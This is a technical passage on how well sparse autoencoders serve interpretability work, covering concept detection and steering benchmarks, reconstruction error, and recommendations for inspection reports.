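An inspector who has labelled examples of a concept can look for it without an SAE by training an ordinary classifier on the full activation vector. To compare the two approaches, Kantamneni and colleagues first chose, for each task, whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data. They then added classifiers that use only a few SAE latents to the options and chose again. An SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new test data fell slightly.

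They had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, so they also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAEs had no overall advantage in any of these settings. When the wording, names or language of the texts changed after training, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the full vector. The main results come from JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, but the core ones also held for top-k SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B.

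An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs when the classifier could use latents from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar apparent advantage. SAE classifiers that used latents from all tokens beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from the published descriptions of SAE latents, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. These are the averages over the four layers:

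| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small number of extra weights.

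Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs must therefore have had a usable latent for most of the concepts, and the descriptions often led to the wrong one. But even the better latents only matched a classifier that uses word counts and none of the model's activations.

These results concern how useful SAEs are for classification. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage. An SAE can therefore lose to logistic regression even if it has found real features.

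### "Changing the latent changes the concept"

To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher sets one latent f to a chosen strength α, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out these steps, following an earlier Anthropic study. Because the decoder is linear, they reduce to

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{new}}) + e = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

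where $z_{\text{new}}$ is the original code with latent f set to α. Everything else in the reconstruction cancels out, and the edit only adds a multiple of one direction to the original vector. A successful edit is therefore evidence about $d_f$ and tells the inspector nothing about the rest of the dictionary. If the latent was already off, switching it off changes nothing. And if the error e contains part of the concept, that part survives the edit.

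A latent that reliably indicates a concept may still be poor at steering a model toward it. In *AxBench*, a language model rated each steered answer on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply. SAEs scored 0.165 and prompting scored 0.894. Latents picked with labelled examples detected concepts better than those picked by description, but steered slightly worse.

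Latents can also steer a feature they never activate on, as some did in Bal's synthetic model. Forcing one of them to a negative strength raised the opposite feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. An SAE with a ReLU never produces negative strengths, so an inspector who only watched the latent's activations would have missed this effect.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* treated SAEs unfairly because its descriptions of the latents were poor. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They kept up to 50 pairs of latents and labels for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On several sites,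 steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

This improvement doesn't come from a more generous test, because Jørgensen and Hansen got roughly the same poor scores as Wu and colleagues when they steered with 100 random latents and their published descriptions. They selected latents partly by a score that predicts steering ability, but removing that score made only a modest difference. Latents chosen just because they activate on a topic could therefore often steer the model towards it.

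The comparison with LoRA is weaker because the LoRA figure comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, probably because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The result also covers only the latents with the best labels, and an inspector may care about a concept that has no such latent.

Strong steering can also damage the model. Wu and colleagues found that with every method, the model got worse at following instructions as the strength increased, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". An effect that appears only at strengths far above those on real text shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it that way.

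### "These latents explain the output"

The active latents never add up to the whole activation vector. Suppose m is an output score, such as the model's score for a particular next word, and g is its gradient with respect to x. Then

$$g \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) = \sum_i z_i\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot e$$

The left side estimates how much this activation vector contributes to the score. The sum on the right gives each latent's share, and the last term gives the error's share. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents have to include the error as a separate term. For example, if three latents contribute 1.4, 0.9 and −0.5 while the error contributes 1.2, the latents account for 1.8 out of 3.0. A diagram with only the three latents would look complete but omit 40% of the effect.

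The error can matter a lot even when reconstruction looks good. A normalised error of 0.1 means that the error vector's length is typically √0.1, or 32%, of the activation vector's distance from the average. The GPT-4 formula gives a normalised error of 0.277 for 1 million latents and k = 128, which corresponds to 53% of that distance.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is predictable, which makes it harder to ignore than random noise. They computed the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, including top-k SAEs with k = 50, on about 247,000 tokens. A linear function of the activation vector explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and a linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

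The second result is possible because the error is part of the activation vector. If an SAE consistently omits certain directions, a fixed matrix can compute the missing part from the activation vector. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted error would then point in almost the same direction as the activation vector. The measured cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

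Larger SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore concentrated in particular contexts, and the average error may understate the error on the passage being inspected. The inspector can compute the error on that passage directly, because they have both the activation x and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Engels and colleagues then looked at the part of the error that no linear map could predict. In the middle layers they studied, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 left the size of this part about the same. The predictable part shrank, which suggests that it contains most of the features a wider SAE would learn. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the predictable part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.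 These differences are modest, so they don't prove that the two parts contain different kinds of structure.

Adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the downstream loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the language model does use the unpredictable part. A better search for the active latents and their strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly affected the unpredictable part. SAEs on earlier components of the model could explain at most about 10% of the total error, so an inspector can trace only a little of it back through the network.

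Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Two follow-up studies found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes, but they can still alter the model's output.

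### Equal scores can hide different losses

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and the same error and still preserve different information. Take two tokens with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two SAEs that each use one latent per token:

| | First token | Second token | L0 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – | – |
| SAE A | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
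| SAE B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |

SAE A weakens the second coordinate, and SAE B weakens the first. If the second coordinate carries the concept the inspector cares about, SAE B is the better choice, but neither score shows this.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version of this using ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a classifier could double its weight to compensate for a halved coordinate. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, a classifier trained to output 1 for the second token and 0 for the first outputs 0.5 for the second token on the original vectors. When retrained on the reconstructions, it outputs 0.2 for that token with SAE A and still 0.5 with SAE B.

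Deshpande then trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and an average k of 32. In each pair, one SAE used the usual loss and the other added a term that penalised differences between ridge predictions from the original and reconstructed vectors. The added term reduced these differences on new data by 10.6% to 11.4%, while L0 stayed close to 31 and the normalised error changed by less than 0.4%.

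On ordinary text, the new SAEs changed the model's predictions slightly less than the standard SAEs did, but they did worse on two other tests. When the model had to complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary", replacing its activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions gave an accuracy 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than using the standard SAEs' reconstructions. On another model, classifiers that used only five latents also did slightly worse with the new SAEs. Anyone inspecting a particular behaviour therefore has to test the SAE on that behaviour.

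### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

SAEs have a clearer advantage when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. The activation-based detectors that outperform SAEs in *AxBench* all require the concept to be specified in advance. An SAE produces candidate concepts without labeled data, and the inspector can then test them by other means.

Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues show how this can work. The punctuation latent was a bad detector of AI-generated text, but it led them to a flaw in the dataset. Another latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences. Its predictions often differed from the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of those sentences did look ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On sentences with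 disputed labels, the latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did.

They later found that logistic regression could also reveal both problems, so neither discovery strictly required an SAE. But the latents revealed them first, and online collections already provide descriptions and examples for many latents. The same SAE can be good enough for exploration, where a wrong lead wastes some of the inspector's time, but too unreliable to certify that a concept is absent, since a missed concept can make a claim of absence false.

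### What an inspection report should include

An inspector who relies on a top-k SAE should report the following, since leaving any of it out could hide a failure that researchers have already seen:

- **The value of k and how they chose it.** Choosing k by reconstruction error alone can favour less reliable latents, as in the paraphrase tests on GPT-2.
- **Reconstruction error and downstream loss, on the inspected text as well as on average.** Errors concentrate on particular tokens. The percentage of loss recovered isn't enough by itself, because it can make a large loss look small. If the report explains an output, it should give the error's contribution next to those of the latents.
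- **Results at several values of k.** In the first version of Bal's experiment, raising k from 4 to 13 cut the error by 97%, but the share of true features with a matching latent fell from 100% to 11%.
- **Results from several training runs.** When Bal repeated the k = 13 experiment with different numerical settings, 82% of the features had a match instead of 11%. A finding that depends on one latent from one run may disappear in the next.
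- **A random baseline.** SAEs with partly random directions have scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability and editing, so a high score needs something to compare it with.
- **An intervention, if the report claims that the model uses a concept.** In *AxBench*, latents that were much better at detecting concepts were no better at steering. The report should give the strength of the edit, say whether the researcher added the error back, and measure the effect on unrelated outputs.
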